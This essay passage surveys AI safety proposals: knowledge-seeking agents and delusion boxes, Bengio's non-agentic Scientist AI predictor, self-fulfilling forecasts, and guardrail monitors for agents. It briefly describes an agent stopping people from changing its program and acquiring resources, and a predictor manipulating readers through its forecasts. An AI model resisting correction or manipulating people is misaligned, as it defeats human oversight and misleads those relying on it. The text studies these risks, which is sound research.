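The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it already knows what it has told the box to show. Suppose it starts with sixteen equally likely environments, eight of which contain a delusion box. Finding a box rules out the other eight. If it then watches the box's output, it can't narrow the possibilities any further. If it observes the world, it may eventually rule out all but one. Ring and Orseau define its utility as minus the total prior probability of the environments that still fit its observations, so it gets −8/16 by watching the box and can reach −1/16 by observing the world. Orseau said in the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked in this way.

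Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version of the agent that already knows its environment, and only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box can't generate random observations. If it could toss coins, each toss would halve the probability of the agent's observations, so the agent would gain utility from noise as if it were knowledge.

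An agent can also avoid the box if its utility depends on the state of the world instead of on its observations. The prospector wants a well, so a box that showed her a picture of one wouldn't help her. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining an artificial agent's utility in terms of the world model it learns. Such an agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate, because it needs them to reach its goal. But its designers must specify the goal in terms of a model they didn't write and may not understand.

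A knowledge-seeking agent would still be dangerous, because finding the truth is itself a goal and gives the agent the same incentive to acquire resources as other goals do. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes such an agent's aim as exploring its entire world optimally. That aim gives it no reason to spare anything that would make an informative experiment. The agent also has to survive to go on learning, so it has a reason to stop people from changing its program.

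### A predictor without a goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that finds the truth without having that as a goal. One part, the world model, generates theories that explain the data. The other part answers questions by averaging over those theories, and it outputs only the probability that an answer is true.

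"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that an AI system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI, the system the paper proposes, would be intelligent but have little ability to act and no goals. The paper defines having a goal as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that sorts medical scans and tries only to get the probabilities right has no goal in this sense. If its designers made it count one kind of error twice as heavily as another, it would have a preference, and therefore a goal.

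Ordinary language models learn to predict what people write, which may include false claims and human ambitions. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds" as an observation, and the claim itself as something that might help explain why they wrote it. Suppose its credence in the claim starts at 0.5. If people would repeat the claim equally often whether or not it was true, reading it many times shouldn't change that credence. An experimental result nineteen times as likely if the claim was false as if it was true would lower the credence to 0.05.

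The predictor could help scientists by ranking experiments by how much they are expected to reveal. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that do have goals. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate program compares these with safety limits before allowing the action.

Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its main published result in 2026 is a mathematical argument for the predictor's safety. The central requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant": developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues then proves that,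 under certain conditions,

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is a hundred, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in ten thousand.

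They argue that R is small because causing a serious catastrophe would usually require many coordinated false answers, which a predictor is unlikely to give by accident. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are reasonable, but the theorem doesn't supply values for R or C, and it doesn't cover disasters that a few honest mistakes could cause. The paper also leaves open how to build a program that sorts all its training text into claims and observations. Its design and conditional proof fall far short of demonstrating that a powerful predictor would be safe.

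### Predictions that make themselves true

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world, because people act on them. Suppose it publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the figure is above one half, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Otherwise they stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. Either forecast, 0.99 or 0.05, would be accurate once published, much as James's climber could accurately believe either that he would make the leap or that he would fall.

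A scoring rule that is proper when forecasts have no effect can reward a harmful forecast when they do. The expected Brier penalty is about 0.01 (0.99 × 0.01) for the forecast of 0.99 and about 0.05 (0.05 × 0.95) for the forecast of 0.05. A system trained to minimise the penalty on its published forecasts would therefore learn to predict the failure and so cause it.

One reply is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest telling the system to assume, for example, that someone will delete its answer immediately. If the bank would then have a 5% chance of failing, 0.05 is the only correct answer. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to build this into training in 2017. A random device hides some of the system's answers from everyone, and only those answers earn a score. The system can't improve its score by influencing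 readers, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but the forecast may be wrong once they read it. If officials read that an epidemic has a 60% chance of spreading and close the schools, the chance may fall to 20%. The original figure was still useful because it estimated the risk if they did nothing, but someone who wants to know what will happen after the announcement needs a different forecast. The system must also give the hypothetical case a probability above zero. Otherwise, probabilities conditional on that case are undefined, and the system could give any answer.

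Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design also answers the other question. The predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, and a separate program looks for one that would remain accurate once published. If there are several, the program chooses by rules people can inspect, such as preferring the one least likely to cause harm. In the bank's case, it would publish 0.05. Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are harmful, but that decision is visible in the rules rather than hidden inside the predictor.

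Consequence-invariant training is meant to stop the predictor from making that choice itself. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. Predicting a rise makes a rise more likely. If up and down differ only in their labels, a predictor that is itself consequence-invariant must treat them symmetrically, so it can't steer the number towards 10 from wherever it is. It could still keep the number near 0, because pushing it back towards 0 from both sides is symmetrical. Even this limited protection isn't guaranteed in practice, since Bengio and colleagues require only the training to be invariant and accept that a partly trained predictor may not be.

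### A predictor in a loop

A user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a skilled burglar would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the predictor would not. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that asking the predictor for plans could bring back the dangerous sub-goals that Omohundro described.

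Such an agent could also misunderstand its own actions. In an example from *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a prize is in one of two boxes. A predictor learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens the right box. It correctly infers that if the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. Suppose someone then uses the predictor to choose a box, without telling it where the prize is. If it picks box 1, it treats its own choice like the expert's and becomes certain that the prize is there, although the real chance is still one half.

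The system avoids this mistake if it treats its own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about what was already in the boxes. Its earlier belief about the expert was accurate, but it needs causal knowledge to use that belief when choosing what to do. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design treats published predictions as interventions for a similar reason.

Supporters of the predictor would give it no memory between questions and have a guardrail check its answers, to make it harder to turn into an agent. Suppose the chance of some harm is 0.1% if the system withholds an answer and 1% if it releases it. Releasing the answer would make the odds of harm about ten times higher, so a guardrail with a limit of, say, a threefold increase would withhold it. These measures should stop careless users. They offer less protection against someone who removes the guardrail and stores the answers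 elsewhere, and the 2026 safety argument explicitly leaves out deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

### Would goal-directed systems win?

Even if a pure predictor is safe, people may prefer agents. A company that wants software written or goods sold will usually pay more for a system that does the work than for one that estimates probabilities. Levine describes competition as a reason people hand decisions to systems they don't understand. If a trading program makes more money than human traders, firms that refuse to use such programs may lose out to competitors that use them.

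The proposed guardrail is the best reply because it lets companies keep using agents and adds a predictor to check what they do. But Bengio said at LawZero's launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). He hoped a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. LawZero then had $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, far too little for training on that scale.

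A guardrail also slows agents down and sometimes blocks useful actions. Suppose a company's agent earns 100 a day without a guardrail and 95 with one, but the guardrail removes a 1% daily risk of an accident that costs 2,000. It then prevents an expected loss of 20 a day and reduces earnings by 5, so society gains 15 a day. But if the company pays only a tenth of the cost of an accident, the guardrail saves the company 2 a day and costs it 5, so the company will leave the guardrail out unless the law requires one. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures aren't enough, and call for legislation and international treaties as well.
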